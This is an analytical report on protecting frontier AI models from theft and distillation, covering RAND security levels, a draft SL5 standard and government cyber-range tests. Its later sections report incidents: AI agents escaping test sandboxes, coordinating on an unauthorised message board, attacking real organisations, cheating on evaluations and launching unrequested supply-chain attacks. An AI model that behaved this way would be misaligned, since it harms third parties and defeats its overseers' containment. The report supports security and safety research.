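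DeepSeek answered an older charge more specifically. During peer review of its paper on the R1 model, which Nature published in September 2025, the company told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI. It accepted that its training data came from the web and so would have included some text written by other companies' models. That reply is about a different model and does not bear on what Anthropic says happened in 2026.

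Tom's Hardware adds that it is unclear whether American developers can fairly complain, since they trained their models on pirated books and scraped articles. It also mentions a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

Anthropic's traffic figures are probably sound, because every request passed through its own servers. Outsiders can't check how Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The government advisory supports Anthropic on five of the seven developers it names, though the agencies may have relied partly on what the American companies told them.

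The evidence on how much the copying helped is much weaker. CyberScoop reported that the agencies described distillation campaigns as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. But Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of its Kimi K3 model comes from distillation and how much from its engineers. It also quotes leaked remarks in which DeepSeek's chief executive said a chip shortage was holding China back. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. If training on Claude's answers were enough to keep up, he would have less reason to worry about chips.

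Blocking distillation at one company can also shift it to another. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. When Fable's safeguards hindered this, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards its staff thought were weaker. Developers can also buy transcripts from resellers whose customers used the American model for ordinary work, which the American company's classifiers are unlikely to detect.

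### What theft adds when similar models are free

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models by about four months. Safeguards on open-weight models offer little protection. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that the sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals someone has removed.

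If an equally capable open-weight model will appear soon, a thief gains only a head start:

Head start = months until an open-weight equivalent appears − months the thief needs to get the stolen model running

In the earlier worked example, theft added 0.45 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that figure assumed open models were a year behind, and that a thief needs one month to get started. The next table shows how the added risk changes as the lag shrinks. One column assumes that the harm grows steadily with the thief's head start, and the other assumes that the thief can do all the harm in two months. All the numbers except the four-month lag are invented.

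| Theft | Open equivalent arrives after | Head start | Added risk if harm grows with time | Added risk if two months are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On release day, open models a year behind | 12 months | 11 months | 0.45 points | 0.45 points |
| On release day, open models four months behind | 4 months | 3 months | 0.12 points | 0.45 points |
| Three months after release, open models four months behind | 1 month | None | None | None |
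| Six months before release, open models four months behind | 10 months | 9 months | 0.37 points | 0.45 points |

For fraud, propaganda or ordinary hacking, the steady-growth column is probably more accurate, and a four-month lag removes most of the reason to steal. Preventing such a theft delays the harm by only a few months, but the delay can still be useful if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the model would find.

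But a coup or the release of a pathogen might take less time than the open models take to catch up. A thief who uses the stolen model for AI research could also keep part of the gain after everyone else can download a similar model. If the stolen model doubled a lab's rate of progress for three months, the lab would be three months further on than it would otherwise have been.

The bottom row matters because the most dangerous models may stay inside the company for a long time before release, or never go on sale, which makes them hard to distil. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. Stealing the weights or getting unauthorised access may be the only way to copy a model that a developer keeps to itself, and the lag between published models is a poor guide to how long a thief would stay ahead.

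How much a thief gains also depends on who the thief is. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026) that Chinese labs may well have very good models that they have not released. If so, the Chinese state may be less than the published four months behind, and so have less to gain from theft. The published lag still applies to a terrorist group, which has no private models.

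Regardless of the lag, anyone with a copy of the weights can also search, unobserved and without a time limit, for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards or make it misbehave. Those inputs may then work against the original for as long as an organization such as a bank or an army uses it.

Finally, the four-month lag could grow. If Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, American companies would make their own weights more worth stealing by stopping it. The House Homeland Security Committee believes that China gives models away as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. If so, the Chinese government could also decide to stop. A security plan that assumes a four-month lag would then be out of date just when stolen weights had become more valuable.

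### What victims miss or keep to themselves

Victims often don't know at first what they have lost. Fireworks began notifying customers on 7 October and initially said it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets, according to 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026). Thirty-three days later it said that the intruders had reached both. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that developers at Notion, a software company and Fireworks customer, believed on 2 November that the breach affected only artificial test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that real customer records might have leaked. A company's early statement that nobody took its weights therefore deserves some doubt, even if the company is being honest.

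Other victims know about a breach but don't disclose it. When a breach at a supplier exposed the email addresses of some of OpenAI's customers in 2025, OpenAI told those affected. Two years earlier, a hacker had taken technical details from the company's forum but no customer data, and OpenAI kept that theft quiet. Jake Moore of the security company ESET said in ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for 'swift move' in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* that many organisations try to keep incidents "under the radar" because they fear for their reputation. Losses of personal data are therefore probably easier to find in the record than losses of secrets, which matter far more for existential risk.

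Distillation is probably overrepresented in the record, because the developer can see the requests arriving and publicity helps it argue for action against its competitors. Quiet copying of weights leaves less evidence, and a company that discovers the theft has little to gain by announcing it. The true difference in frequency may therefore be smaller than the record suggests, although distillation is also much easier than stealing weights and so should be more common.

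If states had secretly stolen the weights of five frontier models, and each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the public had heard of none of them. If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, that would fall to 3%. The lack of well-documented cases should therefore reassure only people who already believe that companies usually detect and disclose such thefts. Governments may also know more than they publish, since the House Homeland Security Committee put part of its report in a classified annex.

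## Security reviews of AI developers and what stronger protection would take

Because so few thefts become public, a company's defences are a better guide to its risk than its record of known thefts. Reviewers can rate those defences on the five-level scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A company at the lowest level, SL1, should be able to stop amateurs, and one at the highest, SL5, might be able to stop the most capable states.

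### How RAND built its scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It combined their suggestions with published cases to list 38 ways of stealing a model's weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional hacking, such as exploiting flaws in software or using stolen passwords. The other five are attacks specific to AI (including distillation), eavesdropping and other unusual ways into protected networks, physical break-ins, compromised suppliers, and human spying. RAND included a method if someone had used it in a real attack, if several experts knew of secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

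The experts scored from 1 (low) to 5 (high) how feasible each method would be for each of the five kinds of attacker. They assumed a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 security. RAND then put each defence in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the methods were probably beyond amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

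The scale is based on expert opinion, and RAND did not test whether companies at higher levels lose fewer secrets. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack methods, and the published scores roughly summarise their views. The experts agreed much more about what amateurs and criminals can do than about what states can do.

RAND warned that its scores may underestimate states' capabilities. Many of its national security experts said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public. The price of a hacking tool can also overstate what an attack costs a state, because a state that already owns the tool can reuse it for very little.

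The scores also apply to one attempt at a time. If a company's defences stop 95% of operations and ten separate operations target it, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds.

### What each level adds

Each level includes all the safeguards of the levels below it. The table gives the main additions.

| Level | What it should achieve | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Probably stops amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic staff training, access only to what each job requires |
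| SL2 | Probably stops most professional hackers acting on opportunity | Weights only on servers, encrypted and with every copy tracked; security tests by outsiders; guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Probably stops crime syndicates and insiders | Far fewer people with access, approval by several people for sensitive actions, an insider-threat programme, checks on suppliers |
| SL4 | Probably stops most routine operations by leading states | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that protect weights in use, vetting of investors |
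| SL5 | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete disconnection from outside networks, supervised access for everyone, hardware and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers |

SL1 and SL2 are ordinary good practice, but they are easy to get wrong. The hackers who broke into LastPass, a password manager company, started by exploiting a software flaw on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a patch became available. SL2 also does not protect against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

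At SL3 the company has to assume that an attacker may already be inside. It gives researchers a program that runs the model and returns only the results, rather than direct access to the weights file. Someone who steals a researcher's password can then query the model but can't easily copy it. The experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

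At SL4 the company builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software. One such protection is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area where it processes the data. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, although in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for everyday use.

Experts were much more divided about limiting how fast data can leave. A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a physical limit can let the answers out while making theft of the weights very slow. At 1 megabit a second, copying one terabyte would take 93 days. The same connection could carry about 31,000 tokens of text a second at four bytes each, which is enough for many research teams. A commercial service that produced a million tokens a second would need a connection 32 times as fast, and a thief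 who controlled it could copy the terabyte in about three days. Some experts thought such limits would be extremely useful and barely disrupt legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to it. Both views could be right, depending on how much data a company needs to send out.

RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker can get through any one layer 80% of the time, they would get through two layers 64% of the time, four 41% and eight 17%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off three of the eight, an attacker who recruits that administrator faces only five, and the chance of success roughly doubles to 33%.

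### Why know-how is harder to contain

Model weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but researchers remember algorithmic insights and can describe them over dinner, which a limit on outgoing data does not prevent. A glimpse of a screen may also be enough to reveal an insight. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the RAND scale to cover these insights, listing 44 ways to obtain them and defining five "insight security levels" matched to the same five kinds of attacker.

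Technical defences can't do much to stop an employee from revealing too much in a conference talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore base their scheme on compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know all of it.

Dividing researchers into sealed teams makes both spying and research harder. Suppose a company has 500 researchers who can all discuss their work with each other. A spy among them could learn everything, and 124,750 pairs of colleagues could have a useful conversation. If the company divides them into ten sealed teams of 50, a spy in one team can learn only about a tenth as much. But the number of pairs who can talk freely also falls by about nine-tenths, to 12,250, though most of the lost conversations would never have happened anyway.

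The first two insight levels require little beyond good corporate practice. The third adds formal classification of secrets, separate network segments and a programme to detect disloyal staff. The fourth and fifth could require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these levels to disrupt research more than the equivalent protection for weights, because the restrictions have to apply to people wherever they go.

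A company that neglects the security of its weights can't protect its insights well, because a stolen model can reveal some of the methods used to build it. The company could still reasonably choose level four for its weights and level two for its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that choice to the company and do not say which insights deserve protection.

The strictest security levels are probably not worthwhile for most insights. At the rate of progress between 2012 and 2023, a method that halved the computing power needed for a given result equalled about eight months of average progress. If rivals are likely to find the method within a few months, there is little point in restricting hundreds of researchers for years. The case for the strictest levels is stronger when an insight makes a dangerous ability much easier to build.

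### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times got the rating from two people familiar with the matter and also cited security assessments that warned of potentially catastrophic misuse. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters' questions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) summarises the finding as insufficient protection against sophisticated attacks by China and other states.

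Anthropic reportedly objected that the reviewers had no access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable because outsiders can't see most of what distinguishes SL3 from SL2, such as how many employees can reach the weights or whether several people must approve a change. But reviewers without access could also miss weaknesses, so the true rating might be higher or lower. On the day of the report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, though he wanted them to assess models and safety measures in general. Until evaluators have that access and publish security ratings, the public has to rely on the companies and unnamed sources.

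The rating "at or just below SL3" is also less precise than it sounds. RAND offered its lists of safeguards as a guide for security teams, not as a pass-or-fail standard, so two competent reviewers could rate the same company differently. If the rating is roughly right, most criminals would probably fail to steal the weights of either company's best models, but a routine operation by a leading state would have a good chance of success.

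Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, defines a security standard called ASL-3, which does not correspond exactly to RAND's SL3. In early 2025 the standard was meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but not against states that targeted Anthropic specifically. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude threats from employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Just over a week later, it applied the standard for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4.

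The exclusion mattered because those employees were best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so on this point Anthropic was aiming lower than SL3. Excluding those employees may have been more honest than promising protection the company could not provide, but the change left the public with less assurance just as a more capable model came out.

In August 2026, after its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic announced a series of security changes. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, and was cutting the number of human and automated accounts that could reach model weights or customer data. It was also blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. The new default suggests that at least some clusters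 had previously allowed such traffic unless someone blocked it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a hidden loyalty, is low. That conclusion depends heavily on trusting insiders, since they are best placed to plant such a loyalty.

### What SL5 would require

The most detailed plan for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of 43 security controls, written as additions to the catalogue of controls that NIST publishes for US government systems. The draft covers only measures that need years of preparation, and a full standard would contain many more controls. The goal is that by 2028 or 2029 a leading developer could move to SL5 within six months of choosing to.

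Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency contributed to the draft. At least three contributors, including Anthropic's deputy security chief, had advised RAND in 2024. The draft is therefore better evidence of what practitioners think they could build than of whether RAND's scale is right.

Under the draft, the developer does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The network contains even more isolated areas called weight enclaves, each in a single building. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Staff have to carry anything larger on encrypted drives. Research experiments designed by an AI system run on confined machines outside the enclave.

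The buildings would resemble the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. The buildings would normally have no windows, and staff would enter through pairs of interlocking doors that admit only authorised people. Staff would have to leave phones and other wireless devices outside. Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the racks holding the most sensitive models would need shielding that reduces those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

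Staff would fall into five levels of sensitivity. Only top-level staff could enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. The company would recheck them every 13 months, and staff at the lowest level every 18 months. From the third level up, staff would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Top-level staff would also face restrictions after leaving the company.

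RAND's 2024 report dealt only with theft, whereas Thiergart and colleagues also address tampering. They propose holding all outside data, including training data, in a separate area until software has screened it for hidden attacks and people have reviewed anything it flags. They acknowledge that even the best existing methods are not good enough to catch sophisticated attackers. They also count a misaligned AI system as a kind of insider threat, but their draft includes no defences designed specifically against one.

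A developer could not sell online access to a model kept on a network with no outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to fully automating AI research and makes more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Critics of secrecy most fear this same kind of company, one with an extremely capable model that nobody outside can use or examine.

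### Why buildings and chips need years of notice

Hardware security features can't be added to a chip after it has been made. SL5 requires chips that can block the computer they are attached to from reading their memory, encrypt everything they send to each other, and detect physical tampering. Existing chips don't do all of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a separate processor, and commercial chips are generally designed on the assumption that nobody will attack them physically.

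The developer therefore has to persuade the chip maker to include these features while the chip maker is still planning the design. If a new chip takes three years from planning to delivery, a developer that wants SL5 chips in January 2029 had to settle its requirements by January 2026, two months before the date on the draft standard. Developers that did not ask early may have to rely on workarounds, such as running only combinations of operations they have already checked for leaks.

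Buildings raise a similar problem, because it is much easier to shield a new data centre than one already full of machines. A developer also has to recruit and vet people before it can use a building that only vetted people may enter.

Because of these delays, a developer could have the kind of model that SL5 is meant to protect before it has SL5, if either of two company forecasts is right. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and they quote Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. Developers could reduce the gap by starting on buildings and chips now, even if they never decide to use them.

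### The cost in money and research speed

Nobody has published a reliable price for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues give no cost estimate, and RAND says only that cost and effort rise significantly with each level. If the extra security added 10% to the cost of a $10 billion data centre, it would cost $1 billion, as much as the best-funded attacker on RAND's scale would spend on a single operation. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing could afford it.

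Slower research may be a bigger obstacle. Programmers couldn't try out code interactively inside a weight enclave, because all code would have to pass testing first. Training one model at several sites would be harder still. Each time the sites combined their work on a trillion-weight model, they might have to exchange two terabytes of adjustments, which would take 185 days at 1 megabit a second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest couriers might carry the data between sites once a day, but they call this speculative and accept that such training may not be feasible.

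A developer that cares only about its lead may reasonably decide against security that slows its research. Suppose it is a year ahead and each year faces a 20% chance of a theft that would wipe out its lead. On average, theft sets it back 2.4 months a year. Security that prevented every theft but slowed research by 20% would also set it back 2.4 months a year, so it would gain nothing. If the developer is only four months ahead, theft sets it back 0.8 months a year on average, and the security sets it back three times as much. These figures are invented, and they leave out the harm a thief could do to everyone else, which is the main reason for wanting SL5.

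Slowing down only the leader could also make AI development less safe. In Armstrong's race model, a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, whether because of theft or because its own security rules slow it down. The rules would shrink the lead less if its closest rivals had to follow them too.

SL5 may slow research less as AI systems do more of the work. Its limits on travel, remote work and conversation slow down people, but they would hardly affect an AI system that already runs inside the secure network. SL5 would therefore disrupt research least at the companies that need it most, though they would still have to slow down their human researchers while they prepared for it.

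### Whether SL5 is attainable

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed about the timetable and about how much protection any safeguards could provide. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 safeguards would stop every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

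Thiergart and colleagues are more hopeful, but they leave some basic questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. Applicants would fill in a version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, but the company could check their answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. Laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely the company can monitor staff after hiring them, and it is unclear how to apply the same checks to foreign citizens.

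Government help could solve much of the vetting problem, but it would also give the government more influence over the company. RAND points out that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. SL5 might therefore keep out foreign spies without stopping the developer's own government from taking the model.

Another open question is whether connections between distant buildings can ever be safe from the most capable states. The draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a fault in one does not expose the data. This would not help if someone broke the mathematics both devices use. Daily Sabah reports that in early December 2026 the NSA said unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other US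 officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread.

Even a company that installed every safeguard could not prove that it had reached SL5. It could hire excellent testers, but not a thousand specialists with a billion dollars, years to spend and methods unknown outside their agency. If the testers failed to get in, that would show only that the company could resist them. Under the current draft, the company's own security chief would also certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance that would provide.

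Installing most of the SL5 measures by about 2029 therefore looks possible for a developer that starts early and gets government help. It is much less certain that the measures would stop the best attackers. They could still be worthwhile if they forced a state to use one of its few top-priority operations instead of one of the hundred or more routine ones it can run each year, but a company close to automating AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation.

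## Tests of AI systems as attackers and defenders

An AI model that can hack lets each attacker on RAND's scale achieve more with the same budget. It can also help a company find its own weaknesses. In 2026, several models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that should have been confined to a laboratory.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. In a range named The Last Ones, a model starts with access to part of a corporate network of about 20 computers and must complete 32 steps to take over the rest. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

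In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to a blog summary, AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. With only ten attempts each, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had finished it before.

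AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would take. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. At the revised rate, the length would grow nearly sixfold in a year, rather than 2.8-fold.

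Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI can't tell by how much. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also timed human experts on only some of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to build it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route planted by its designers. The model starts without a password and has to gain administrative control of the research network. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*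 (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to completion | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra fits within the time and money that RAND assumes an amateur attacker has, so RAND's budgets may no longer be a good guide to what each kind of attacker can do.

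An amateur can't yet buy this ability from OpenAI, though. AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. OpenAI says the public version has stricter limits and users need separate verification to use its security functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. Someone who stole the weights could remove those limits. Others may later get this ability from open-weight models, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects to match Astra at hacking during 2027, Help Net Security reports.

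### What a range without defenders cannot show

The Last Ones has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Zero Energy added automated protection, but nobody was watching the network or trying to remove the intruder.

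If defenders were watching, a faster attack would be more likely to go unnoticed. If a security team had a 5% chance of spotting an intruder in any given hour, an attack that took 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would go unnoticed 11% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, that would rise to 45%, even if the newer model were no better at hiding. The 5% is invented, and a model might work more slowly to avoid notice if it had evidence of monitoring.

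Some evidence suggests that models are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same set of short challenges. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for Sol, and 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. This seems to contradict the Zero Energy result, but the two organisations used different targets, and "hardened" has no agreed meaning.

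Zero Energy was also easier than AISI intended, because a configuration error gave the models too much access to internal systems at the start. The network had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that most companies accumulate. Some of these would have made an attack easier. The test ended when the model gained administrative control, but a thief who wanted model weights would still have to move terabytes of data past any limits the company had set.

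The models may also be more capable than the tests show, because AISI caps the number of tokens a model may use and gives it fairly simple software to work with. A skilled person steering the model might get further. But a model can also get a high score by cheating, and AISI found cheating in every one of its evaluations of hacking ability.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. There is much less public evidence about the best-defended government networks. US senator Mark Warner's claim about Mythos and classified systems is second-hand and disputed, so it deserves little weight compared with tests whose design and errors are public.

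### Agents that reached real systems

On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed a break-in that had lasted from 11 to 13 July. Four days later OpenAI found that a swarm of its AI agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

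METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored rather than steal the answers.

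Running so many agents turns a small chance of escape into a large one. If each of 1,200 agents had a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out, there would be a 70% chance that at least one did. If the agents could exchange messages, the others could follow it out. A second, independent barrier that failed once in 100 attempts would cut the 70% to about 1%.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems. The models didn't need to break out of anything, because the internet connection in an outside tester's environment had been left open by mistake. They had been told there was no connection. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

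On 4 August, AISI reported an incident of its own. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. To prevent this, AISI would have needed to notice what the model was doing and stop it. Stronger containment would not have helped, because the model was already allowed to use the internet.

Anthropic's preliminary view is that its models explained away signs that the systems were real and pursued a narrow goal recklessly. It suspects that faulty training tasks, on which a model can sometimes score well by cheating, contributed. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that this kind of training can cause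 the behaviour, but not that it caused the July incidents.

OpenAI's models have shown the same problem. In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to cut off the internet by default, check this before each test and monitor the model as it works. It also asks them to let the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. Finally, it asks them to forbid the model to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access, because a ban still applies if the model finds a connection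 and concludes that it does have access.

Isolation may not keep a test secret from the model. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sandbox and took some precautions to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

An AI developer therefore has to protect its models from theft and also stop them from breaking into other people's computers. Measures such as blocking outgoing traffic help with both, but monitoring designed for employees may miss an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour.

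### Attacks on encryption

Encryption protects data that has to leave a guarded building. Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) explains that a large enough quantum computer could break the methods that most of the internet has relied on, such as RSA, but nobody has built one that large.

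Post-quantum cryptography is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its leading methods use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, the sender hides a message by moving a short distance away from a grid point, and finding that point again is very hard without the key. In 2024 NIST published two lattice-based standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns improve efficiency but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

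In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering. The model worked for about 60 hours with occasional human guidance. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack cut the estimated work of breaking one full-size version from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would still need about ten million years to break that version. But Anthropic says HAWK would need keys twice as large to restore its former security, which would remove much of its appeal.

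On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, based on work by unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It is faster than earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Two invented formulas show how that can happen, where *n* is the size of the key:

Old attack: 2^(n/5) steps

New attack: 2^((log₂ n)³) steps

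For a key of size 1,024, the old attack takes about 2²⁰⁵ steps and the new one 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so an attacker would use the old one. For a key of about a million, the old attack takes 2²⁰⁹⁷¹⁵ steps and the new one only 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. Neither attack is practical, but the new one shows that making keys larger adds much less security than people had thought.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers, assessed the real algorithm. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports the group's estimate that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would not break the smallest versions of the standards. Several members had seen the results before publication, so the assessment was not rushed. Anthropic published a version of its main claims that a computer can check, which makes a mathematical mistake less likely.

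The group expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether any improvement could make it practical. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the result "a limited signal" that structured lattices might have weaknesses. The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

The review group still recommends moving to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break existing methods with far fewer operations than the new attack needs. It also recommends combining methods based on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group also wants NIST to approve a wider variety of methods, even if some are slower. The draft SL5 standard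 requires two encryption devices in a row, which would be safer if they were built according to this advice.

### The statements of 2 December

Two days after Anthropic's papers came out, the NSA warned that AI companies' discoveries posed a "significant threat" to encryption. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director jointly denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not reconcile the two statements in its report, which the Korea Herald carried as *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

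Both statements could be true if the threat is serious but some years away, or if it affects only a few important systems. The NSA was addressing operators of classified and military networks, who have more reason than most to act on an early warning. Neither statement identifies the systems, the discoveries or the companies that made them.

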